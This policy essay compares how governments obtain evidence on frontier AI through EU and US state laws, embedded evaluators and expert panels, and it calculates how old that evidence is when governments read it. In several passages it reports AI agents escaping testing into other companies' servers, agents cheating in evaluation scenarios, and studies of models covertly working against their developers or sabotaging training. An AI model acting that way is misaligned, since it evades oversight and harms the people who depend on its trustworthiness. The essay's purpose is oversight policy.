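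The US and China may still be able to exchange a few facts. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites their earlier statements that humans should control nuclear weapons. Each side had decided this for its own reasons, and the negotiators only had to settle how and when to announce it. Warnings about a runaway AI agent could work similarly, since both countries would want to receive them.

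Before the September summit, researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, raised such a case, citing reports that an OpenAI agent had escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If an agent from one country did the same to a server in the other, an official could use the channel to explain within hours what had happened and that it was not a deliberate attack. Other governments would find out only if Washington or Beijing told them.

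## Can governments require the evidence by law?

Companies choose what to tell the G7, and the British institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A law can make disclosure and testing compulsory. Since August 2026, EU officials have been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and test the models. California, New York and Illinois have passed broadly similar laws that make the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require outside audits.

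These laws are so new that they have produced little that other governments can read. In late 2026, outside evaluators instead got the deepest access from companies that let them work inside. The companies helped set the terms and could withdraw the access.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers must keep technical documentation on each model. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", they must also test it, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

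The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer, including for a refusal, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

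The Act sets out these powers in Articles 91 to 93. Officials normally start by asking for information. If the answers are inadequate, or if they want to investigate a systemic risk, they can test the model through its ordinary interface or ask for deeper access, including to the source code. They can appoint independent experts to do the testing. In an extreme case, the Commission can take a model off the European market. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, did not directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

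The rules are less specific about outside evaluators whom the companies bring in themselves. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models calls for "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define "appropriate", and that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. A developer could therefore give evaluators a few days with a finished model and argue that it had done enough.

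The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers well. A report by Pour Demain, a policy group, found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030, according to Lawfare. To help it find problems, the Office has opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

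### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Office also has a panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Unlike the UN Panel, it advises officials who enforce a law. Its members can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if they need it for their work.

Their most important power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. They can issue one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it is capable enough to fall under the stricter rules. The AI Office can then evaluate the model, but does not have to. The experts also advise on how to classify and test models, and help national authorities that supervise AI products.

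The Commission chose the members through an open call. They serve renewable two-year terms, and no country can have more than three members. At least 80% must come from countries in the EU, the European Economic Area or EFTA, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists ten people from elsewhere, including two Americans and one Chinese national. Yoshua Bengio is also a member, so he now has a role in three of the expert bodies that advise governments on AI.

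Panel members may not work for a developer of general-purpose models or have a contract with one during their term, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. It is not obvious how this strict rule applies to contracts between a developer and a member's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, heads Apollo Research, which agreed in November 2026 to assess models inside OpenAI. Excluding everyone with such a connection would deprive the panel of some of the people who know most about testing frontier models.

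The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions no qualified alert. Officials had held their new powers for only three months by then, and early requests for documents may well stay confidential, so it is too soon to call the powers unused or ineffective.

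Governments outside the EU will not automatically benefit even if the AI Office uses its powers often. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but they give technical documentation to the Office only on request, and officials have to protect any trade secrets in it. Those governments would depend on what the EU decided to publish.

### Three American state laws

In the United States, testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the main binding duties come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law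 also protects employees who raise concerns.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold as California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's shorter deadline helps a regulator who may need to warn others, but a company will often know little about the cause after three days, so officials should expect incomplete first reports.

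Illinois has gone furthest in requiring verification. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California's law requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any.

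An audit's value will depend on what the auditor checks. If a company writes its own safety framework and the auditor confirms only that staff followed it, the company can pass with weak promises. The auditor could still catch a company that skipped its own tests to release a model sooner, which readers can't learn from a published framework.

The fines are small. California and New York both set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold. The largest developers would hardly notice a fine that size. They may care more about a public lawsuit from a state attorney general, especially if it showed that they had made false statements about safety.

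The public can read the frameworks and the reports on new models. Developers can redact these to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, though in California they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use only internally. The state exempts both the incident reports and the summaries from its public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents that does not identify the companies.

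A foreign government can therefore read a Californian company's safety plans within days but may wait a year to learn about an incident, and may never learn which model caused it. The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts in California if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers would not necessarily qualify. Several American developers reported such escapes in 2026. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits them for reporting the escapes but observes that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered or verified what had happened.

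### Evaluators who work from outside

Private and non-profit evaluators can fill part of this gap without legal power. Gray Swan, a security company, tests released models and publishes their scores by name. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) measured how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A government department choosing an agent can use those figures straight away, whereas AISI has often withheld the names of the models it tested.

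But testing a finished product has limits. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise inside a company long before release. For example, a model might interfere with the training of its successor. The risks also depend on the company's monitoring and how its staff respond to warnings. Apollo believes tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

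METR, the non-profit that received AISI's transcripts after the July incident, has had more information than a customer could get. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark every conclusion that rests on evidence the public cannot see. This is good practice, but METR still depended on Anthropic to answer its questions fully.

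In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, an unusually large amount for a group of this kind. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. An auditor has to check every requirement in a defined set, while an evaluator can choose which questions are interesting enough to investigate.

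### The promises of September 2026

Companies began to offer much deeper access in September 2026, after the escapes alarmed the public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day.

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent committee of the board oversee it all.

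The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text acknowledges that legislation may eventually make sense. He was also considering a ten-person board to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). As Mascellino reports it, the accord does not give any government the auditors' findings.

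Anthropic acted first, and in October began giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment led some people in the field to call for new regulation, which suggests that METR is willing to publish findings that cause trouble for its host.

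OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving four organisations, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation | What it will assess | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training records |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model from that run, and monitoring records |
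| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a few models, at least one of them for internal use only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers on site who analyse the models' internal workings |

Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful results, can teach the model to cheat. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR can set its own priorities within the agreed run. Goodfire's role is less independent because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work but welcomes the extra help.

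The access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will not have access comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

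### When a company can still keep a finding private

The publishing rules in the pilot are more troubling than the missing messages. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the confidential evidence behind it. Apollo's staff also can't publish what they learn from an OpenAI employee unless the company formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. They can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain such limits as essential.

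Transluce controls the text of its report, but it has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it found that OpenAI's tests missed serious deception in such a model. It could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not include the result in the public version. The agreement does not provide for giving the full report to any government. Apollo considers internal models the most worrying, so this restriction withholds some of the evidence that evaluators were given access to find.

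In September, more than 100 researchers and others had asked for better terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have the access that senior employees have when they assess risks, private conversations with staff, and protection from lawsuits and other retaliation. Companies could ask for redactions for a limited time, but only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic's published terms come closer to this than OpenAI's do. The letter has no legal force, so a company that breaks its conditions faces only criticism.

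### What a usable report would contain

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a good warning about all these arrangements. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and still write a report from which a minister can't tell what anyone tested or how far to trust the result. To be usable, a report should give:

- the exact claim that the evaluators tested, the version of the model and the date, and whether the public can use that version;
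- the method, including the number of attempts, any limits on time or computing power, which safeguards were off, who graded the answers and how uncertain the score is;
- the access the evaluators requested, what the company refused, and how this affected their conclusions;
- the conclusions that rest on evidence readers cannot see, with an explanation of every redaction;
- who paid for the work, who approved the staff, and what ties they have to the company;
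- any disagreement among the evaluators or with the company, and the questions they could not answer.

Some evaluators already do parts of this. METR marks conclusions based on private evidence, and Transluce has promised to list the requests that OpenAI turns down. Evaluators' methods deserve as much attention as their access. In the Network's first joint test, the teams had to compare code and transcripts to explain a gap between their scores.

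A government also needs to know how to interpret an evaluator's findings. An evaluator could report "We found no evidence of sabotage" after a thorough search or after spending a week on the wrong records. Evaluators should therefore say what kinds of sabotage their tests would probably have caught. This is difficult, but AISI did something similar when it explained what its hacking tests of Mythos could not show.

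### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry that sensitive information could leak through outsiders. Details of training methods are worth a great deal to competitors, and stolen model weights could end up with criminals. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a small non-profit will struggle to match the security of a large AI company.

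In its 2024 report *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, suggested that evaluators could query a system through a controlled interface without possessing it. In OpenAI's pilot, the work stays on the company's own premises and devices. These measures answer most of the objection to giving evaluators access. They help less with publication, because a finding about a secret training method may be impossible to explain without revealing the method.

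When a report contains secrets, the law could require evaluators to give the full version to a regulator and publish one with the secrets removed. The regulator could then check whether each redaction protected a secret or only spared the company embarrassment. OpenAI's board committee can check redactions in the pilot, but it is a poor substitute for an outside authority because it oversees the company on behalf of the foundation.

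### The cost of compliance

Frequent reports and audits take staff away from other work, and different deadlines in three states could add paperwork. The state laws limit this burden by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Because the laws are similar, a company can also reuse most of its documents across states and meet the shortest deadline.

The largest developers can afford to comply. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than twice AISI's 2025 budget. But under the revenue threshold, a new company with little income could train a dangerous model and escape the strictest rules. A threshold based on computing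 power will miss more models as developers learn to train them with less of it.

### Who pays the auditor

The objection about dependence is the hardest to answer. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has reasons beyond the evaluation fee to stay on good terms with developers. The September letter advises companies not to use evaluators they do other significant business with.

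Transluce is taking no payment for the OpenAI pilot, but unpaid evaluators can still face other pressures. Joe Bak-Coleman, who helped to call for an IPCC-like body in 2023, has criticised AEF-1, the standard that Transluce and METR use to describe their independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also thinks no such standard can deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access.

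That last point applies to every voluntary arrangement here, including the better ones. METR's willingness to publish an awkward assessment of Anthropic is encouraging, but it is one case, and Anthropic was keen at the time to show that its new policy worked. A rival that cared less about its reputation for safety could invite a different assessor.

A law can remove much of this pressure if the regulator chooses the evaluators, pays them from a levy on all large developers and guarantees their access. The AI Act already does part of this by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to test a model and fine a developer that refuses them access. Before its first audits in 2028, Illinois could set rules on who may act as an auditor and how often a company must change auditors. Neither step would stop an evaluator from hoping for a later job at the company, so regulators would also need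 to require a waiting period between evaluating a company and working for it.

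## How old is the evidence when a government reads it?

New York's law will give AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. At the other extreme, the latest IPCC volume on physical climate science covers papers accepted up to January 2021, and the first volume of the next assessment will not appear before April 2028. Most evidence on AI reaches governments at a speed between these two, and the regular reports can be compared with a simple calculation.

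### Calculating the age of a report's evidence

Suppose a panel publishes a report every T months and stops accepting new evidence L months before each one. The newest evidence in a report is L months old on publication day and L + T months old just before the next report comes out. If a government consults the latest report at a random time, the newest evidence in it will be L + T/2 months old on average.

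These figures are minimums, because most of the evidence in a report is older than its newest item. The UN Panel's July 2026 report, for example, includes data on how many teachers used AI in 2024.

For the IPCC's last physical science volume, L was about six months. The IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021) gives a cut-off of 31 January 2021 and a release date of 9 August. The lag was almost the same for the other two volumes, judging by the launch dates in a guide from Germany's climate service centre, GERICS (2023). *Cut-Off Dates for literature to be considered for AR5* (2012) gives 15 March 2013 as the cut-off for the previous physical science volume, so T was about 94 months. The evidence was therefore between 6 and 100 months old, averaging 53 months, or almost four and a half years. This assumes the same lag for both volumes and ignores the IPCC's narrower special reports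 of 2018 and 2019.

The UN Panel has not stated a cut-off date. The newest dated source in its report is a news story from 1 June 2026, a month before publication, so L is probably about one month. With one report a year, the evidence will be 1 to 13 months old, and 7 months old on average. The first gap between reports should be slightly shorter, because Mila says the next edition will inform the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

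The second edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), so L is two months. If a government relied on a yearly edition alone, the newest evidence it had would be 2 to 14 months old, and 8 months old on average.

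The Key Updates reduce the evidence's age, but they cover different subjects. The *First key update* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), on capabilities, appeared on 15 October 2025, about eight and a half months after the first edition and three and a half before the second. A government is more likely to read the evidence during the longer gap, so the average age becomes L + (T₁² + T₂²) / 2(T₁ + T₂), where L is the lag and T₁ and T₂ are the two gaps. If the update also had a two-month lag, the evidence on capabilities was 5.5 months old on average and never older than about 10.5 months.

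*Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), which covered safeguards, followed in November. Because it appeared so soon before the next full edition, it reduced the average age of the evidence on safeguards only to about six months. Publishing it in the summer would have helped readers more.

### Why tests and standards need other measures

An evaluation describes one version of one model, so the useful figure is the number of days from the model's release to the published result. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 was published seven days after the model's release. Testers could publish before a release, but more often a government with early access learns the result before the release and everyone else learns it afterwards. An evaluation also goes out of date when the developer changes the model, even if no one has scheduled another test.

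A standard's maximum age is the time it takes to publish plus the interval until its next revision. ISO/IEC 42001 took about 40 months if work began in August 2020, and its revision would typically follow five years after publication. Just before that revision, companies would be following a text begun about 100 months earlier, the same as the IPCC's maximum. That age is tolerable for rules about who is responsible for a system, but too old for a list of hacking tests.

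### Who published what about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release, so the day counts below start at the announcement. The 2027 dates depend on both expert groups keeping to their yearly schedules.

| Date | Days | What other governments could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2026 | −63 | The Safety Report appears, with evidence from before December 2025 and so nothing on Mythos |
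| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces the model and publishes its own technical report |
| By 14 April | 7 or fewer | AISI publishes its hacking tests |
| 13 May | 36 | AISI publishes better results for a newer version |
| 12 June | 66 | A US export-control order already covers the successor, Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | 85 | The UN Panel describes Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws |
| 8 July | 92 | The American testing centre includes a Mythos Preview score in a report on a Chinese model |
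| 2 August | 117 | The EU's AI Office gains the power to demand documents and test models |
| February 2027 | About 300 | The next full Safety Report could cover the model |
| May 2027 | About 400 | The UN Panel's first comprehensive report could return to it |

AISI was fast because it had prepared. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and had been running cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones. The British government may therefore have known some results before the announcement.

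Outsiders used the published results almost at once. By 14 April, Willison (2026) was discussing an inference from them in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. The writer Drew Breunig had inferred that defenders may have to outspend attackers in the search for flaws, because the model got further when AISI let it process more text, which costs money.

The UN Panel took 85 days, which is quick for a synthesis, but by then Anthropic had a successor model. The delay doesn't explain everything the Panel left out. Its report does not cite AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, which had been public for at least eleven weeks, so even a short lag doesn't ensure that a panel will find and use new evidence.

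The other routes could not have measured the model's abilities that spring. The OECD's capability ratings were too old, its incident monitor does not test models, and the Network published guidance but no scores. A standards committee that started work on the day of the announcement and took the usual three years would publish in April 2029. Given the lag and interval calculated above, an IPCC-style panel that had just passed its cut-off would first cover Mythos Preview in August 2034.

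### How much AI changes while a report ages

If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*a*/*d*) in *a* months. The UN Panel puts *d* at four to seven months, so task length would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 4 in eight months, the average age of the evidence in a yearly Safety Report.

In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. A minister reading that report in December 2026 would be relying on evidence at least a year old. If task length kept doubling at the same rates, the half-hour would by then have grown to between 100 minutes and four hours. That is an extrapolation, and a fourfold increase in task length does not make a system four times as dangerous.

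On CyberGym, a hacking test that asks an AI agent to reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. An official with year-old evidence would have believed the best models failed most of these tasks when they could complete most of them.

Estimates of how fast AI is improving have gone out of date too. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that AI hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

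Other findings go out of date more slowly. Machine translation into Tigrinya may improve with the next model, but a shortage of trained teachers or the lack of a clinic will not disappear in four months. A delay therefore matters less for much of the UN Panel's work than for the Safety Report's chapter on capabilities.

### What the extra months pay for

The IPCC's last physical science volume received 23,462 comments on its first draft and 51,387 on its second, and governments sent 3,158 more on the final draft. No assessment of AI has had scrutiny on that scale. Oweke argues generally for long cycles, which give reviewers time to examine drafts thoroughly.

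Final approval by governments adds less to the age of the evidence than its reputation suggests. For the volume on reducing emissions, IPCC's *AR6 WGIII (Mitigation) Report Schedule* (2021) set the cut-off at 11 October 2021. Governments then had nine weeks to review the final draft before they met to approve the summary in March 2022. If the IPCC dropped this review and approval and published two months after the cut-off, as the Safety Report does, the average age of its physical science evidence would fall by only four months, from 53 to 49.

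The long interval between reports matters far more. The emissions volume took three years from its first author meeting, in April 2019, to publication. If the IPCC kept the same procedures but started each volume as soon as it finished the last, the evidence would be between 6 and 42 months old, and 24 on average. That average would be less than half the present one, but the evidence would still be too old to describe the abilities of frontier models. The schedule would also require unpaid scientists to work continuously and governments to agree on the timetable.

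Under this schedule, the newest evidence in an IPCC report gets the least outside review. Experts finished commenting on the second draft of the emissions volume in March 2021, but authors could add papers accepted up to October. Only governments had a formal round of comments after that. Cut-off dates can also move, and the IPCC extended the one for the physical science volume by four months (SCNAT's *IPCC*).

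The Safety Report's process suggests that a yearly report can still be seriously reviewed. Outside specialists read early drafts, then government nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and 18 companies commented on a combined draft. If the UN Panel added an eight-week round of outside review after its cut-off, the average age of its evidence would rise from seven months to nine. That is a reasonable delay for an annual report that governments may quote for a year.

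Replication is harder to fit in because a second institute needs time and access to the model, but skipping it can mislead governments. If Singapore's team had published its first mathematics score from the Network's joint test without comparing software with the other teams, a government reading it would have badly underestimated the model.

When a danger is urgent, the best compromise is to publish a dated result, label it preliminary, and check it afterwards. The British and American institutes labelled their Kimi K3 assessment "preliminary". A bank that has to repair its software cannot wait for a second laboratory to check the result, but a parliament writing a law usually can.

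### Updates and rolling assessments

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who run the Safety Report, acknowledged in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly edition is too slow to keep up with AI.

Publishing more often lowers the average age of the evidence, but by less each time. With a two-month lag between cut-off and publication, one report a year gives an average age of 8 months, two evenly spaced reports give 5, four give 3.5 and twelve give 2.5. The average can never fall below the lag. After about four issues a year, the writers would gain more by shortening the lag, and reviewers would probably have stopped reading every issue.

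In a rolling assessment, writers update individual findings when the evidence changes instead of waiting for a new edition. The UN Panel's members say they will do something like this, updating their report progressively during the year and adding thematic briefs. They could revise the section on hacking every month and leave the section on farming alone until a significant study appears.

The drawback of updating a report is that readers may not know which version they have. Two delegations could arrive at a negotiation with different texts of the same report, and a reviewer who approved the text in March would not have approved a sentence added in June. The Panel could avoid much of this confusion by dating each finding, naming the model versions it is based on, keeping old versions online and freezing one edition a year for the Global Dialogue.

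### Could AI speed up the synthesis?

Researchers who work on the IPCC's reports have considered how AI could be used in climate assessments. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three uses: finding relevant papers, drafting the assessment and explaining the finished report to readers. Its scenarios differ in how far people trust AI and how much of the work it does.

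In the scenario most relevant to speed, AI agents continuously search the literature and update draft chapters, and a log lets authors verify each change. Authors check and manage more than they write. This could shorten the interval between reports, but it would do little to reduce the weeks that governments spend reviewing the final draft.

Buck and colleagues think AI could also widen participation. They cite a survey in which researchers who were not native English speakers needed 91% more time to read papers in English and 51% more to write them. Translation tools could reduce that disadvantage, so a ban on AI might favour authors from rich, English-speaking countries.

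They worry most that a faster text could have less authority. Scientists and governments reach a shared understanding partly by arguing over the evidence, and they would lose some of that understanding if a machine did the work. Interest groups could also use AI to produce rival assessments from the same papers. An official chatbot might give different answers to two officials who asked it the same question. The IPCC's member governments would have to agree by consensus on any comprehensive policy for using AI, which could take a long time.

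The paper consists of thought experiments, so it provides no evidence of how accurate an AI-written assessment would be. Two of its concerns are more serious for a panel on AI than for the IPCC. Agents restricted to peer-reviewed databases would miss much of the relevant material, including AISI's online post about Mythos Preview. The most capable tools come from companies whose products the panel has to assess, and a model might summarise evidence about its own developer too favourably.

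For now, the safest use of AI is to search widely for new evidence and flag findings that may need revision, while people judge the studies and write the conclusions. An automated search could have alerted the UN Panel's members to AISI's evaluation. Checking a suggested source takes a few minutes, but checking a chapter drafted by an AI model could take almost as long as writing it.

### The routes compared

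The table gives the age of the newest evidence in each synthesis and, for the other routes, the delay that matters most to a government outside the country or company concerned.

| Route | Age or delay | Basis and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment | 6 to 100 months, average 53 | Physical science volumes with cut-offs in 2013 and 2021 |
| UN Panel's annual report | 1 to 13 months, average 7 | Cut-off inferred from the newest source |
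| Safety Report, full editions only | 2 to 14 months, average 8 | One edition a year |
| Safety Report with Key Updates | 2 to 10.5 months, average 5.5 | Capabilities only, 2025 schedule; same lag assumed for the update |
| National institutes' tests | About a week after release or announcement | Mythos Preview and Kimi K3; institutes keep many other results private |
| The Network | 20 months from first meeting to first guidance | No regular scores for new models |
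| ISO/IEC standard | About 40 months to publish, then about 60 to revision | ISO/IEC 42001; start date estimated |
| European standard | About 41 months from request to legal effect | EN 18286 |
| OECD capability ratings | 19 months old in June 2026 | Ratings of systems from November 2024 |
| OECD incident monitor | Up to 4 days after an event | Unverified news reports |
| G7 company reports | 15 months between versions of the questionnaire | Companies' own accounts, with no common cut-off |
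| EU AI Office | No fixed date | Officials decide what to publish |
| California's disclosure law | Day of release for model reports, up to about a year for incidents | Incident summaries do not name companies |
| Evaluators inside companies | About a month from access to first publication | METR at Anthropic, October to November 2026 |

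## Who can influence the findings of each body?

The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of the model's release. Such speed is of little use if someone with a stake in the result can change the assessment or hold it back. Governments, companies and donors can influence an assessment in five ways: by appointing the assessors, paying for the work, controlling access to the evidence, approving the text or stopping publication. The table shows who holds each power, but not whether they have abused it.

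| Route | Who appoints the assessors | Who pays | Who grants access | Who approves the text | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Bureau of experts, mostly from governments' nominees | Governments, voluntarily | Rarely an issue | Governments, line by line for the summary | Any government that withholds consensus on the summary |
| UN Panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Three governments and a private fund | Nobody; published work only | Its 40 members | Nobody, but the Assembly can end its mandate |
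| Safety Report | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Britain, through AISI, with Mila's help | Nobody; published work only | Chair and writers | Nobody directly, but sponsors can end the series |
| UK institute (AISI) | British government | British government | Developers, except for open-weight models | AISI | AISI or its ministry |
| US testing centre at NIST | Commerce Department and White House | Federal budget | Developers, except for open-weight models | The centre and its parent agency | White House |
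| Classified US tests | NSA and other agencies | Federal budget | Developers, voluntarily | The agencies | The agencies |
| The Network | Member institutes | Members' governments | Developers, except for open-weight models | Members jointly | Members, who need not share results |
| Standards bodies | National standards bodies | Experts' employers, sales, some EU grants | Rarely an issue | National bodies, by vote | A large enough minority of national bodies |
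| OECD ratings and monitor | OECD staff | Mainly member governments | Nobody; public sources | OECD staff | OECD leadership |
| G7 company reports | Each company assesses itself | Each company | Each company | Each company | Each company |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | The law | Commission | Commission |
| US state laws | Developers; outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Developers | Developers | Developers or auditors | Developers can redact; states can withhold incident reports |
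| Evaluators inside companies | Evaluator and company, by agreement | Company or donors | Company | Evaluator | Company, for some findings |
| Evaluators outside companies | The evaluator | Clients or donors | Nobody, for released models | Evaluator | Evaluator |

The UN Panel and the Safety Report have the most freedom at the end of the process because neither needs permission to publish. Governments still take part earlier. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists serving officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI.

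### What governments do with a power of approval

The best-known case of governments cutting an assessment is the summary of the IPCC's 2014 report on reducing emissions, which delegates met in Berlin that April to approve. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described the session in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). Delegates accepted the section on his subject only after the authors had deleted almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the examples. Any sentence that made even one government uncomfortable had to be removed.

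Governments also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Some developing countries feared that the groupings would count against them in the treaty talks then under way. The full report kept the material, but ministers are much less likely to read it.

Berlin was not typical. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach and colleagues, compared successive drafts of IPCC summaries and found that government review and approval generally made them longer, by 17% to 53%. Text shrank where the subject was politically sensitive and delegates could not agree. In the one summary the researchers followed from start to finish, authors made most of the changes before the delegates met. Some of the researchers had helped run an IPCC working group, so they knew the process well but also had a reason to defend it. Additions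 can also weaken a finding, as when a delegation attaches qualifications to it.

Defenders of approval reply that it commits governments to the result. The IPCC's 2021 summary on physical science opens its findings by stating that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters agreed to that sentence, so their negotiators cannot easily dispute it.

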